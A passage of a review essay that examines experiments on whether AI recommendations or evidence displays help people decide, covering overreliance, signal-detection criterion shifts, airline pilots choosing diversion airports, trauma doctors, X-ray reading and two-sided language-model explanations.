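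The answers suggest that people had their own theories. Participants most often mentioned a university degree, age and part-time work, which all had considerable weight in the model. The fourth most mentioned factor, satisfaction with life, had far less weight.

### Why did the house-price experiment come out differently?

The two experiments differ in so many ways that no single comparison can isolate the cause.

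| | House prices (Le and colleagues) | Incomes (Kornowicz) |
|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | Three | Two |
| Cases per participant | 12 | 4 |
| Characteristics per case | 6 | 20 |
| Cases the AI got right | 50%, by design | 75% |
| What participants knew about its accuracy | It could be wrong | Correct 77% of the time |
| Form of the evidence | Bars for one price band at a time | Bars and text for both sides |
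| Group without AI | No | Yes |
| Overreliance reported | Yes | No |

The AI's accuracy seems the most likely explanation. In the house-price experiment, the recommendation was wrong half the time, so people lost little when it was hidden. Hiding it removed something useful in the income experiment, where copying the AI would have given a better score than the average of any group except the one that saw only the recommendation.

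Some older results that Kornowicz reviews fit this. In a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan, whose AI was right 87% of the time, highlighting the words behind a prediction helped people slightly, and adding the prediction helped them more. In a 2020 experiment by Carton and colleagues, the AI performed worse than the participants, and neither explanations nor recommendations helped. Another 2020 experiment, by Lai and colleagues, fits less well, because explanations helped but recommendations added nothing.

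But neither Le and colleagues nor Kornowicz varied the AI's accuracy while keeping the displays the same, so this explanation is untested. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) allowed the AI's accuracy to vary substantially across 320 participants, each with 20 test cases. It studied explanations written by language models, but the same approach would work for comparing evidence with recommendations.

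The number of possible answers could also matter. The house-price participants benefited from evidence about the other two bands, but when there are only two answers, a two-sided explanation of a recommendation already contains everything an evidence-presenting display can offer. Nobody has tested this by running the same task with two answers and with three.

The buttons do not fully explain the conflicting results. The contrast between choosing evidence and being shown it is blurred, because in the house-price experiment the chart for "low" was already open at the start and participants had to open only the others. Kornowicz thinks the open chart could have anchored people. More importantly, his own displayed-evidence group did no better than the recommendation group (0.185 against 0.173), so the results would still conflict without considering the buttons.

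The two results may not conflict much. The gap between those two groups has a rough 95% interval from 0.02 in favour of evidence to 0.04 in favour of the recommendation, and the gain from evidence in the house-price experiment was 0.023, at the edge of that range. With only four cases, each participant's score was noisy. Le and colleagues' participants also had some practice first, while Kornowicz's went straight from the instructions and a short comprehension test to the first person. Both differences could have hidden a modest benefit of evidence. Kornowicz considers his task the more objective of the two, which is partly justified because his participants knew where the median was.

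The stronger result of the house-price experiment was that overreliance fell. Kornowicz's experiment can't contradict that result, because he did not report overreliance and it can't be inferred from average Brier scores.

His data are public, so someone could still count how often participants ended up on the same side of 50% as the AI when the AI was wrong. The count would be rough because the average participant saw only one person whose income the AI had misjudged, compared with six misjudged houses for Le and colleagues' participants. If each participant's four people were drawn at random from the 20, about 28% of participants saw no one the AI had misjudged, so they could not have shown overreliance.

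## Does a recommendation change which errors people make?

Recommendations seem to make people say "yes" more readily, which affects the mix of their errors even when their accuracy barely changes. The main evidence is an experiment that Michaela Benk of the University of Zurich and Tim Miller reported in March 2026 in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*. Like Kornowicz, they found no significant difference in accuracy between people with recommendations, people with evidence and people with no AI. They then looked at how often people saw something that wasn't there and how often they missed something that was, which an average score doesn't show.

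They explain the worry with two imaginary forensic analysts. Laura's software proposes a suspect, highlights the evidence and shows high confidence. She finds it convincing and agrees. Sergio's software proposes nobody but lets him explore other readings of the data, and he ends up naming the same person. Both are right this time, but if the proposal made Laura settle for less evidence, she will accuse more innocent people over many cases.

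### Sixteen words and a possible theme

Benk and Miller used word puzzles instead of suspects, basing them on the British television quiz *Only Connect*. Participants saw 16 words and judged whether a specific theme was present among them. The words included red herrings, so people could wrongly accept an impostor theme or wrongly reject a real one. Participants who said the theme was present also had to pick the words that supported it.

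The researchers recruited 320 people in the UK through Prolific and kept 290 after exclusions. Participants did ten training puzzles with feedback and then ten test puzzles without it. The AI was simulated: GPT-4 had produced its output in advance, and the researchers calibrated that output to be right 70% of the time. They assigned participants at random to five groups:

- The control group had no AI.
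- The recommendation group saw the AI's yes-or-no verdict.
- The explanation group saw the verdict with an explanation and cues about how uncertain it was.
- The exploration group saw the verdict and could explore alternative interpretations.
- The evidence group explored evidence and uncertainty with no verdict.

The exploration group comes close to the mix of recommendation and full evidence that the house-price experiment lacked.

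### Two numbers instead of one

Benk and Miller used signal detection theory to separate the kinds of error. Psychologists first applied the theory to perception, such as whether a listener can hear a faint tone. It assumes that each case makes an impression on a person, and that true cases make a stronger impression on average than false ones. But impressions vary, so some false cases make a stronger impression than some true ones. The person says "yes" whenever the impression is stronger than a threshold, called the criterion.

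Two rates describe the result. The hit rate *H* is the share of true cases to which the person says "yes", and the false-alarm rate *F* is the share of the other cases to which she also says "yes". Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, give the formulas that Benk and Miller use:

*sensitivity:* d′ = z(H) − z(F)

*criterion:* c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means the person can't tell the two kinds of case apart. A positive c means she leans towards "no", and a negative c means she leans towards "yes".

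Suppose Ann detects 60% of the themes and raises false alarms on 10% of the puzzles without one. The z values are 0.25 and −1.28, so her d′ is about 1.5 and her c is +0.51. Ben detects 90% of the themes but raises false alarms on 40% of the puzzles without one. His z values are 1.28 and −0.25, so his d′ is also about 1.5, but his c is −0.51. If half of the puzzles have a theme, both get 75% of them right. Ben's higher false-alarm rate would make him a worse choice for deciding whom to arrest, but accuracy and sensitivity don't show this difference.

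The distinction has been useful in radiology and jury research. In 1949, the president of the Radiological Society of North America pointed out that radiologists sometimes classified the same X-ray differently. Stanislaw and Todorov explain that this was partly because the radiologists used different criteria. Radiologists then learned to go through all the images with a lenient criterion and re-examine the positive ones with a strict one. In jury research, the wording of the instructions on reasonable doubt changed how willing jurors were to convict, but not how well they told guilty defendants from innocent ones.

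### Lower criteria with a recommendation

All three groups that saw a verdict had significantly lower criteria than the control group, but the evidence group did not. The intervals below are rough estimates calculated from the standard errors that Benk and Miller report.

| Group | Criterion compared with no AI | Rough 95% interval | Did it fall between training and test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | −0.19 (p = 0.002) | −0.31 to −0.07 | Yes (p = 0.0015) |
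| Explanation | −0.34 (p < 0.001) | −0.46 to −0.22 | Yes (p < 0.0001) |
| Exploration | −0.21 (p < 0.001) | −0.33 to −0.09 | No |
| Evidence | −0.09 (p = 0.137) | −0.21 to +0.03 | No |

The shifts are fairly small. If five of ten puzzles have a theme, one extra "yes" lowers c by 0.2 to 0.3, so the verdict led people to say "yes" about once more in ten puzzles.

The shift was largest with explanations, which fits the skin-image experiments, where written explanations made lay people follow the AI more. Being able to explore alternatives did not undo the effect of the recommendation. This moderately supports Miller's original proposal, because it suggests that adding evidence to a recommendation doesn't have the same effect as removing the recommendation.

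The difference between evidence and a bare recommendation could be due to chance, though. Benk and Miller compared each group with the control group, but they report no direct test between the evidence group and the others. The evidence group's criterion was 0.10 higher than the recommendation group's, with a rough interval from −0.02 to +0.22 if the groups were about the same size. Only the gap of 0.25 between the evidence group and the explanation group is clear. Benk and Miller conclude that people with evidence keep the standard they would have had without AI. The data are compatible with that conclusion but don't establish it.

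Sensitivity did not differ significantly among the five groups. It rose from training to test in all of them, and most in the evidence group. Benk and Miller suggest that a recommendation discourages the thinking people need to get better at the task, and they refer to a "lack of sensitivity improvement" in the recommendation group. But that group improved too, and they report no test of whether the evidence group improved more. So far, the evidence group's larger gain is only a hint that they are right, though it would fit the meal experiments in which people learned only when they got an explanation without a recommendation.

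None of the four AI groups became significantly better than the control group at telling real themes from impostors. This is a bit disappointing, because advice that is right 70% of the time contains useful information, and people who used it well should have improved.

### Less evidence, or a second opinion?

Benk and Miller interpret a lower criterion as a lower standard of evidence. A simpler explanation is that people sometimes copied the AI.

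Copying the AI on some puzzles can lower a participant's c even if she demands as much evidence as ever when she judges for herself. Suppose a cautious participant working alone finds 26% of the themes and has a false-alarm rate of 5%, which gives her a c of about 1.14. Suppose also that the AI is right on 70% of the puzzles with a theme and 70% of those without, so it answers "yes" far more often than she does. If she copies its answer on one puzzle in ten, chosen at random, and judges the rest as before, her hit rate rises to 30.4% and her false-alarm rate to 7.5%. Her c falls by 0.17, which is nearly the whole shift in the recommendation group, and her d′ hardly changes (1.00 to 0.93).

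She is arguably right to count the verdict as evidence. After a "yes" from a fairly reliable source, she needs less evidence from the words on the screen to answer "yes" herself, and after a "no" she needs more. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) makes this point about warning systems and similar aids, where a person can decide better by using a different criterion for each output. Benk and Miller averaged over all the puzzles, which mixes the two criteria.

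Other experiments show people shifting in both directions. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, gave volunteers pairs of faces labelled "same person" or "different people". Each pair had one label for half of the volunteers and the other label for the rest, so the labels contained no information about the faces. Volunteers told matching faces from non-matching ones equally well with and without labels, but the labels moved their similarity ratings by one step on a seven-point scale. It made no difference whether the volunteers believed a computer or a person had supplied the label.

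In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior*, participants who automatically received an algorithm's prediction made accusations about 30% of the time, significantly more often than participants without the algorithm, as Benk and Miller would expect. But that rate is an average of 40% for people the algorithm classified as lying and 13% for those it classified as truthful.

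Benk and Miller could check this in their data by calculating c separately for puzzles where the AI's verdict was "yes" and puzzles where it was "no". If people had simply become more lenient, c would be lower than the control group's for both sets. If they were copying or weighing the verdict, c would be lower than the control group's after a "yes" and higher after a "no".

The drift over time can be interpreted in the same two ways. Benk and Miller describe the recommendation as a "moving anchor" that gradually reshapes people's strategy. But participants could also learn from the feedback in training that the AI was right more often than not, which gave them reason to follow it more in the test phase, when they had no feedback to rely on. The control group's stable criterion rules out an effect of practice alone, but not growing trust in the AI.

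### When is a lower criterion worse?

A lower criterion produces more hits as well as more false alarms, so whether it does harm depends on what each error costs and how common the true cases are. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* sets out the standard formula for the best criterion, which in terms of the puzzles is:

*best c* = (1 ÷ d′) × ln [(puzzles without a theme ÷ puzzles with one) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss)]

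If half of the puzzles have a theme and both errors are equally bad, the logarithm is zero and the best criterion is neutral. Ann's criterion of +0.51 would be best if a false alarm were about 2.2 times as bad as a miss, and Ben's would be best if that ratio were reversed.

Without AI, people in Benk and Miller's study were already reluctant to answer "yes", and the study's statistical model puts their criterion at +1.16. The recommendations moved them towards neutral, but even the largest shift, a drop of 0.34, leaves them at +0.82, still leaning clearly towards "no". For the cautious participant above, a drop of that size would raise hits from 26% to 38% and false alarms from 5% to about 10%. With themes in half of the puzzles, her accuracy would rise from about 60% to 64%. She would be worse off only if a false alarm were more than about two and a half times as bad as a miss.

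A lower criterion may well be harmful in forensic analysis, since a false alarm can put an innocent person in prison. In cancer screening, a miss is often worse, so a lower criterion might help patients. Benk and Miller describe nothing in the puzzle task that made one error more serious than the other. Their warning about false accusations comes from the story of Laura and Sergio.

The figure of +1.16 also needs some caution, because it is the intercept of a model that apparently includes participants' age and knowledge of the task. An intercept is the model's prediction when the other variables are zero, so unless the researchers rescaled those variables, +1.16 is the prediction for someone aged zero with no knowledge of word puzzles.

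The baseline average of 1.16 for c also seems too high to describe a typical participant. A hit or false-alarm rate of 0% has no finite z value, so researchers have to adjust it. According to Stanislaw and Todorov, the most common adjustment replaces 0 with half a response. With ten puzzles in a phase, five of them with a theme, someone who says "no" to all ten would then score about 1.28, the highest possible c. An average of 1.16 would mean that people said "yes" to fewer than one puzzle in ten. Benk and Miller don't say which adjustment they used, how many puzzles had a theme, or whether a "yes" supported by the wrong words counted as a hit. They do describe unaided participants as conservative, so the true baseline was probably above zero. But if it was only slightly above zero, the recommendations could have pushed people past neutral, making them say "yes" too easily.

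Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, had people judge 160 pairs of photographs, of which only 16 showed two different men. Participants were equally accurate whether they received the software's similarity score or just its verdict, but receiving just the verdict made them more inclined to answer "match". Since 90% of the pairs did match, this shift has little effect on average accuracy, but the errors it adds are all missed mismatches. At a border, such errors would let people travel on someone else's passport. The comparison is a useful parallel to Benk and Miller's, although the score was hardly neutral evidence, because participants knew that anything above 0.5 meant a match.

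Benk and Miller also connect the criterion to human oversight of AI, citing *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024). But that paper is about detecting the AI's inaccurate or unfair outputs, while people in the puzzle study were detecting themes. Someone who says "yes" more readily will accept more of the AI's false themes, but will also overrule it more often when it has missed a real one. A lower criterion for themes therefore doesn't tell us whether people had become worse at catching the AI's errors.

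*Beyond AI advice* (2026) models that question by treating correct advice as the signal and the user's acceptance of advice as a "yes" response. In this model, a neutral attitude to advice works best when the person and the AI are about equally accurate. Leaning towards acceptance helps when the AI is more accurate, but can hurt when the person is more accurate. Benk and Miller chose a task of comparable difficulty for people and AI, so their participants would not have done well by always trusting the AI or always distrusting it.

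### How equal was the performance?

The title's claim of "same performance" is based on Brier scores that did not differ significantly, which isn't evidence that they were equal. To show equality, researchers have to decide how large a difference would matter and then show that the data rule out a difference that large. Benk and Miller don't report the groups' average scores or intervals for the differences between them.

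With about 58 people in each group and 20 puzzles per person, the experiment was probably too small to detect a difference of four percentage points in the share of correct answers. The largest shift in criterion would be expected to produce about that gain if the baseline really was as strict as reported and half of the puzzles had a theme. So the recommendations and the evidence may each have improved performance slightly, although people also took longer to decide with the evidence.

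The equal sensitivity is uncertain for similar reasons. Adjusting rates of 0% and 100% can distort d′, as simulations in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects* (Hautus, 1995) showed. Participants with few puzzles and strict criteria will have many such rates. The formula for d′ also assumes that impressions of true and false cases vary by the same amount, which researchers can't check from yes-or-no answers. If the assumption is wrong, a change in criterion alone can alter d′.

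### Were the experts really experts?

Benk and Miller conclude that experts are just as susceptible to the shift as novices. They base this on finding that participants who knew more about the task had higher sensitivity but did not differ in their criterion.

These participants were members of the public who knew more about this sort of puzzle. They had no professional training in weighing evidence, and their careers didn't depend on their answers. Benk and Miller list studies with experts as future work.

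The analysis shows only that knowledge did not predict the criterion across all five groups, two of which never saw a verdict. Benk and Miller report no test of whether the shift was smaller among more knowledgeable participants, which is needed to tell whether knowledge protects people from a recommendation. Knowledgeable people could have been less affected by the verdict without this showing up clearly in the overall average.

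## What has been found with doctors, pilots and other professionals?

Professionals follow bad recommendations too, and it isn't clear that showing them evidence instead would prevent it. In the most relevant experiment, six of eight airline pilots accepted a flawed recommendation. Four of eight made the same choice when they saw only hints about each airport, as did one of eight with no AI. The difference between six and four could easily be chance. Trauma doctors made the best decisions when the display included a recommendation, but they gave most of their answers before the recommendation appeared. The other studies with clinicians compare evidence with recommendations less directly.

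### Thirty-two pilots and a closed airport

Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, put 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator and had them choose where to land when they could not reach their destination. The pilots worked for four German airlines and had a median of 2,500 flight hours. Each faced the same three situations: an engine failure after leaving Geneva, a passenger's suspected heart attack over the sea north of Tenerife, and the sudden closure of Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. A tablet showed a table of airports with the weather, runway details, flying time and remaining fuel for each.

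The pilots were in four groups of eight:

- The no-AI group had the plain table.
- The recommendation group saw up to three recommended airports once the emergency began. Yellow and red highlights marked where an airport barely met a criterion or failed it.
- The hints group saw highlights during normal flight as well as in the emergency, but no recommended airport.
- The combined group had hints in normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

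The hints are fairly close to evidence-presenting AI, because they show the pilot what counts against each airport and leave the choice open, but they don't show what counts in an airport's favour. The recommendation group also had the highlights, but only after the emergency began. The hints group therefore differed both in having no recommendation and in having the highlights earlier.

The closure of Hamburg tested whether pilots relied too much on the AI. The AI recommended Hanover, the usual alternative, which has good ground connections to Hamburg. But every other flight to Hamburg also had to divert, and in the real incident behind the scenario, Hanover filled up. The AI did not take traffic into account. The researchers had told the pilots that it considered only what was in the table, and four pilots in an earlier focus group had raised the traffic problem unprompted. Zhang and colleagues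 counted pilots as overreliant if they chose Hanover without considering traffic.

| Group | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Compared with no AI (one-sided test) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 | |
| Recommendation | 6 of 8 | p = 0.02 |
| Hints | 4 of 8 | p = 0.14 |
| Hints, then recommendation | 3 of 8 | p = 0.28 |

Zhang and colleagues tested each AI group only against the group without AI. Comparing recommendations with hints (six of eight pilots against four of eight) using the same kind of test gives a two-sided p of about 0.61. They would have needed nearly 60 pilots in each group to reliably detect a real fall from 75% to 50%. The one significant result is also fragile, since multiplying its p-value by three to correct for the three comparisons gives 0.06.

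The combined group saw the same recommendation as the recommendation group but was misled by it half as often, which you would not expect if the recommendation itself were the whole problem. With eight pilots per group, though, this difference could also easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.31).

The pilots who did best had a tidy table of facts and no AI judgement, and seven of them chose Berlin. In the AI versions, Berlin's slightly wet runway appeared in red, although pilots considered it harmless. "To me, red is always intuitively, it doesn't look so good," said one pilot in the hints group, who looked at Hanover for that reason. This is a general problem for AI that presents evidence, because whoever decides which facts to emphasise can steer the user without recommending anything.

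Recommendations did change how pilots approached the decision. After the engine failure, all eight pilots in the recommendation group started from the AI's suggested airports, while most of the hints group came up with their own options. When Hamburg closed, only two pilots in the recommendation group thought of traffic, and both had set the AI's suggestions aside to think for themselves.

The experiment provides almost no evidence about pilots rejecting good advice. After the engine failure, 30 of the 32 pilots chose the airport that the AI favoured, including seven of the eight who had no AI. The heart attack scenario was meant to produce disagreement, because the focus group had preferred to stay in Europe and the AI favoured Casablanca. But 31 of the 32 pilots chose Casablanca because it was about ten minutes closer.

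Seventeen pilots found the recommendations helpful or wanted them added, and eleven rejected them or found them unhelpful, while every pilot accepted the hints. But 30 of the 32 said the quick overview of information was most useful, and even the version without AI provided that.

### Trauma doctors and a late recommendation

*To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a recommendation adds anything once doctors have a good summary of the patient. (Krzysztof Gajos, who ran the meal experiments, was one of the researchers.) Thirty-four doctors and a nurse practitioner from six American health systems listened to recordings about 12 badly injured children, based on real cases. They decided whether each child needed a blood transfusion and whether each needed neurosurgery. Each recording lasted about 90 seconds, and participants had another 30 seconds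 to finish answering.

Each participant had three cases with no AI, three with a summary of the patient's state, and six with the summary plus recommendations. The summary built up as the recording played, picking out abnormal findings and colour-coding changes in vital signs. The recommendations appeared at the end. The researchers simulated the AI and made nine of each participant's 12 recommendations correct.

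The summary did not sort the findings into evidence for and against an intervention. Mastrianni and colleagues had included a layout like this, inspired by Miller, in their early mock-ups, but several of the physicians they interviewed preferred mock-ups that highlighted abnormalities and changes over time. The experiment therefore fairly tests the effect of adding a recommendation to information, but tests Miller's design only indirectly.

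The overall percentages below come from Drexel University's news article *How and When Could AI Be Used in Emergency Medicine?*, and the other figures come from the researchers' paper.

| Display | Correct decisions | Final answer given during the recording | Final answer given after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 55.8% | 56% correct | 55% correct |
| Summary | 56.3% | 55% correct | 65% correct |
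| Summary and recommendation | 64.4% | 64% correct | 68% correct |

Participants did significantly better with the summary and recommendation than with no AI. Their estimated odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high (95% interval 1.21 to 2.70), after adjusting for differences between cases and participants. The summary alone brought no significant improvement. The difference between the summary with a recommendation and the summary alone, which matters most here, was not significant either (odds 1.44 times as high with the recommendation, interval 0.96 to 2.14, p = 0.15).

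Mastrianni and colleagues conclude that recommendations can be a useful addition to information, but the timing of the answers makes this hard to accept as it stands. The two displays with a summary showed the same kind of information until the recording ended, when one added a recommendation. Yet most of the gap in accuracy came from final answers given during the recording, of which 64% were correct in one condition and 55% in the other. Among answers given afterwards, the gap was only three points.

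About four out of five final answers in the recommendation condition came before the recommendation was on the screen. The "during the recording" column excludes participants who answered early but changed their minds after seeing the recommendation, though including them would lower the 64% by only a point or two. The recommendation can't have improved answers that people gave before seeing it and never changed. Perhaps people listened more carefully when they expected the AI to check them, or the cases were easier, or it was luck.

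Wrong recommendations did little visible harm. Accuracy did not differ significantly between decisions with a right recommendation and those with a wrong one (p = 0.47), though this comparison includes the third of decisions that participants had finished before any recommendation appeared. In 71 decisions, a wrong recommendation appeared before the participant had finished. The participant's final answer matched the AI's in 34 of these, which is an overreliance of 48% by the usual formula. But in 26 of those 34, the participant had already given the wrong answer before the recommendation appeared. In the other eight, the participant gave the wrong answer afterwards, and only two of those participants' decisions switched from a right answer to a wrong one.

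Participants often didn't follow good advice. Correct recommendations appeared in time for 203 decisions, but participants still got 69 of these wrong. In 51 of the 69, they had already chosen the wrong answer before seeing the recommendation and kept it. Only 15 times did a participant switch from a wrong answer to the right one because of a correct recommendation. Anyone who had waited for the AI's recommendation and copied it would have been right 75% of the time, well above participants' accuracy in any condition. Ignoring the AI seems to have been a bigger problem for these doctors than following it.

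### Two maps for every X-ray

In *From Oracular to Judicial*, Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) gave doctors an argument for each possible answer and no recommendation. They call the design "Judicial AI" because the doctor hears both sides and rules on the case. Sixteen spine surgeons and radiologists looked at 18 difficult X-rays and decided whether each showed a fractured vertebra. They first answered alone, then saw two activation maps and could revise their answer. One map marked the areas of the image that supported "fracture", and the other marked the areas that supported "no fracture".

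Cabitza and colleagues report an overall accuracy increase of 0.24, which is remarkably large for a pair of maps if it means 24 percentage points. Experienced doctors improved significantly on complex cases (p = 0.045), and less experienced doctors benefited less.

In *How to Explain in XAI?* (2025), Caterina Fregosi, one of the researchers, reports that the experienced doctors' accuracy rose by 0.99 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.50 to 1.47. An interval that far from zero would normally come with a p-value much smaller than 0.045, so the two figures probably come from different calculations. She also reports that accuracy with the maps was "not inferior" to unaided accuracy, meaning that a statistical test ruled out a drop of more than a set amount. Testing for such a drop was the study's main purpose, because the researchers wanted to be sure that weighing two arguments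 didn't overload doctors before they compared the design with a recommendation.

It's unclear whether the maps caused the improvement, because every doctor examined every X-ray twice, and a second look at a hard image may help by itself. A group that looked twice without any maps would have settled this. The study also had no group that received a recommendation, so we also don't know whether the doctors would have done even better if the AI had told them its answer.

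The maps also differ from the evidence that Miller had in mind. Fregosi describes the explanations in this design as persuasive and "not necessarily factual", since each one argues for its side. Unlike the house-price bars, two equally persuasive arguments would not help the doctor tell which answer the evidence favours. They may make her think harder, but any improvement would have to come from what she already knows or notices in the image.

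A 2025 follow-up, *Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI* by Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, does include recommendations. It describes an experiment with medical students and clinicians in Milan, for which data collection was still under way. Each participant diagnoses ten cases adapted from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Five come with a single recommended diagnosis and an explanation, and the other five come with arguments for two rival diagnoses. One group of participants gets both sets of arguments from one system, while the other gets them from two competing systems.

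Fregosi expects recommendations to produce more accurate diagnoses and the rival arguments to leave doctors feeling more responsible for their decisions. To her credit, she predicts that her own design will do worse on accuracy. But the planned comparison is seriously weakened because everyone sees the ten cases in the same order, with the five recommendations first, so no case is tested with both designs. If people do better in the second half, the cases may have been easier or the participants may have warmed up. Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge the problem of order and suggest varying it in future.

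The experiment will also provide little evidence about overreliance, because each participant will have only one chance to follow bad advice. Fregosi's plan sets the accuracy of the recommendations at 80%, or one wrong recommendation in five cases.

### Miller's skin lesion becomes software

The closest thing to Miller's original example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that Le, Miller and colleagues built and described in *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024). The user uploads a magnified image of the lesion and picks one of seven diagnoses. The software then finds features in the image and shows how strongly each supports or counts against that diagnosis, using the same weight-of-evidence measure as the house-price bars. It illustrates each feature with five other images that share it.

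Some versions give the features medical names such as "irregular pigmentation". Others learn the features without labels and call them "Feature 1" to "Feature 8", so the doctor has to work out what each one means from what its examples have in common. Unlabelled features can capture patterns that nobody thought to name, but a doctor will find it harder to dismiss a feature as irrelevant if she isn't sure what it is.

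Le and colleagues tested the models on 140 images. Those using weight of evidence performed about as well as the ordinary image classifiers they started from. In one comparison, the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, was 80.6% with eight unlabelled features and 80.3% for the original classifier. So a developer may not have to give up much accuracy to get this evidence. The tool's paper left the opinions of medical experts to future work.

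The same group returned to skin cancer diagnosis in *From Evidence to Decision* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024), with the dermatologist H. Peter Soyer as a co-author. According to the tutorial *Understanding the Web Interface of Hypothesis-Driven Decision-Aid*, participants could open the evidence for any of seven diagnoses and then set a slider for the likelihood of each. This design is much closer to Miller's proposal than the trauma summary or the X-ray maps, because users have several diagnoses to choose from and can follow up the ones they suspect. A supplement, *Domain 2*, lists interview questions about the advantages and disadvantages of the recommendation-driven and hypothesis-driven interfaces.

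### Does experience protect people?

*Comparing Explanatory and Exploratory Explainable User Interfaces for AI-Supported Clinical Decision-Making* (Fredriksdotter, Kuratomi Hernandez and Quintero, 2026) offers the most direct evidence on experience. In the study, 17 clinicians, including doctors, nurses and paramedics, judged patients' risk of sepsis with two versions of a prediction system. One version explained its prediction with a fixed chart and a short clinical text, and the other let clinicians explore the model interactively. Both showed the prediction, so the study compares two kinds of AI that recommend. Each clinician judged three patients with each version, and the AI was wrong about one of the three.

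Average accuracy was 72.5% with the fixed explanation and 74.5% with the interactive one, a difference of one decision out of the 51 made with each version. As in the skin-image experiments, clinicians moved towards the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong, which had opposite effects on accuracy that the average doesn't show.

Among clinicians with intensive care experience, 86% resisted the wrong prediction whether the explanation was fixed or interactive. Among the less experienced, 50% resisted it with the fixed explanation and 20% with the interactive one. These percentages fit groups of only seven and ten people, which would make them six of seven, five of ten and two of ten. If so, the apparent harm from the interactive version is a difference of three people, and Fredriksdotter and colleagues did not test it for significance.

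The pattern does agree with the X-ray study, in which experienced doctors benefited more from the opposing maps. A plausible explanation is that evidence is most useful to people who already know how to judge it. Cabitza and colleagues suggest that weighing two arguments overloaded the less experienced doctors, but those doctors might instead have known too little to tell which argument was better. If either explanation is right, AI that presents evidence would be least helpful to junior staff working alone, who might be the people hospitals most want AI to support.

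General experience may matter less than knowing something relevant that the AI has left out. The pilots were highly trained, but many still overlooked the traffic at Hanover. They had little practice at this kind of decision, having made a median of 1.5 diversions in their careers. Those who avoided the mistake mostly did so because they thought of the other planes, which weren't on the display.

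The trauma study doesn't support a simple rule about seniority either. Mastrianni and colleagues included in their statistical model whether a doctor was still in training, but did not report it among the factors associated with accuracy. They also did not report whether trainees and senior doctors responded differently to the recommendation. One trainee, a surgical resident, worried that in a real emergency they might "be more afraid to go against what the AI says".

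Researchers cannot assign people different levels of experience, so the senior and junior clinicians in all of these comparisons may also differ in age, confidence, familiarity with software and much else.

### When there is no time to explore

Miller limited his proposal to decisions that leave time for exploring the options, and the pilots' behaviour suggests that he was right to. During the heart attack, which was extremely urgent, pilots tended to check only the first airport in the table, so evidence about the other six was of little use to them. When Hamburg closed and they had plenty of time, they looked further and came up with their own options.

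But pilots over-relied on Hanover in the one scenario with no time pressure, so haste doesn't explain that mistake. Giving people more time may not be enough to make them question a recommendation.

In the trauma study, time pressure was instead a problem for the recommendation. Participants gave about half of their first answers before hearing the findings of the physical examination. An AI that waits for all the information before making a recommendation will often be too late, but recommending earlier will make it wrong more often. Displaying evidence partly avoids this dilemma because the display can be updated as facts come in, without having to give an answer.

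Neither experiment isolates the effect of time pressure. The pilots' three scenarios differed in much more than urgency, and all the trauma cases had a similar time limit. To find out whether evidence loses its value when time is short, researchers would have to give people the same cases and displays with different deadlines.

Letting people explore their options with the hints before anything goes wrong may be a way around the problem. Pilots who had hints could work out during normal flight where they would go in an emergency. When the passenger fell ill, several already had a plan, and in the combined group the AI's recommendation of Casablanca merely confirmed it. That group also decided faster than the one with recommendations alone, though the evidence for this is weak (p = 0.07). Preparation helped less when Hamburg closed, because pilots had mostly planned for a quick landing and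 had to start again to find a convenient airport near their destination.

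## What happens when the AI argues both sides in words?

People follow an AI's wrong answers less often when it argues both sides instead of only the one it favours, but they may also reject more of its right answers. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, found both effects with the ChatGPT of summer 2023. Participants who read only the Wikipedia passages behind the arguments did at least as well. Experiments in which two AIs debate seem to provide stronger support for two-sided argument, but most compare it with a single AI designed to be wrong half the time.

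### Two paragraphs about Neptune

Si and colleagues asked 80 people on Prolific to each judge whether 20 claims were true or false. The claims were hard because they came from a dataset whose contributors try to fool other people. One true claim was that Neptune has more than 13 moons and has been visited by only one spacecraft.

Each of five groups had 16 people. One group saw only the claim, and another also saw the ten most relevant paragraphs from Wikipedia. The one-sided group saw a short explanation that ChatGPT wrote using those paragraphs, which included its verdict. For the two-sided group, ChatGPT followed two separate instructions, one to explain why the claim was true and one to explain why it was false. Participants saw both explanations side by side, with no overall verdict. The last group saw the paragraphs and the one-sided explanation.

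| What participants saw | Correct when the AI's verdict was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and one-sided explanation | 87% | 43% |

The columns split the claims by whether the verdict in the one-sided explanation was right, as it was 78% of the time. Each claim had only two possible answers, so anyone who got a claim wrong in the right-hand column, where the verdict was wrong, gave the same answer as the AI. These errors count as overreliance, which fell from 65% with one-sided explanations to 44% with two-sided ones (p = 0.009), while underreliance rose from 13% to 27% (p = 0.008).

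By these figures, the two-sided group was correct on about 69% of all claims, compared with the 74% that Si and colleagues report for the one-sided group. Two-sided explanations raised accuracy by 21 percentage points where the AI was wrong and lowered it by 14 where the AI was right. At those rates, they would give higher overall accuracy only with an AI that was right less than 60% of the time.

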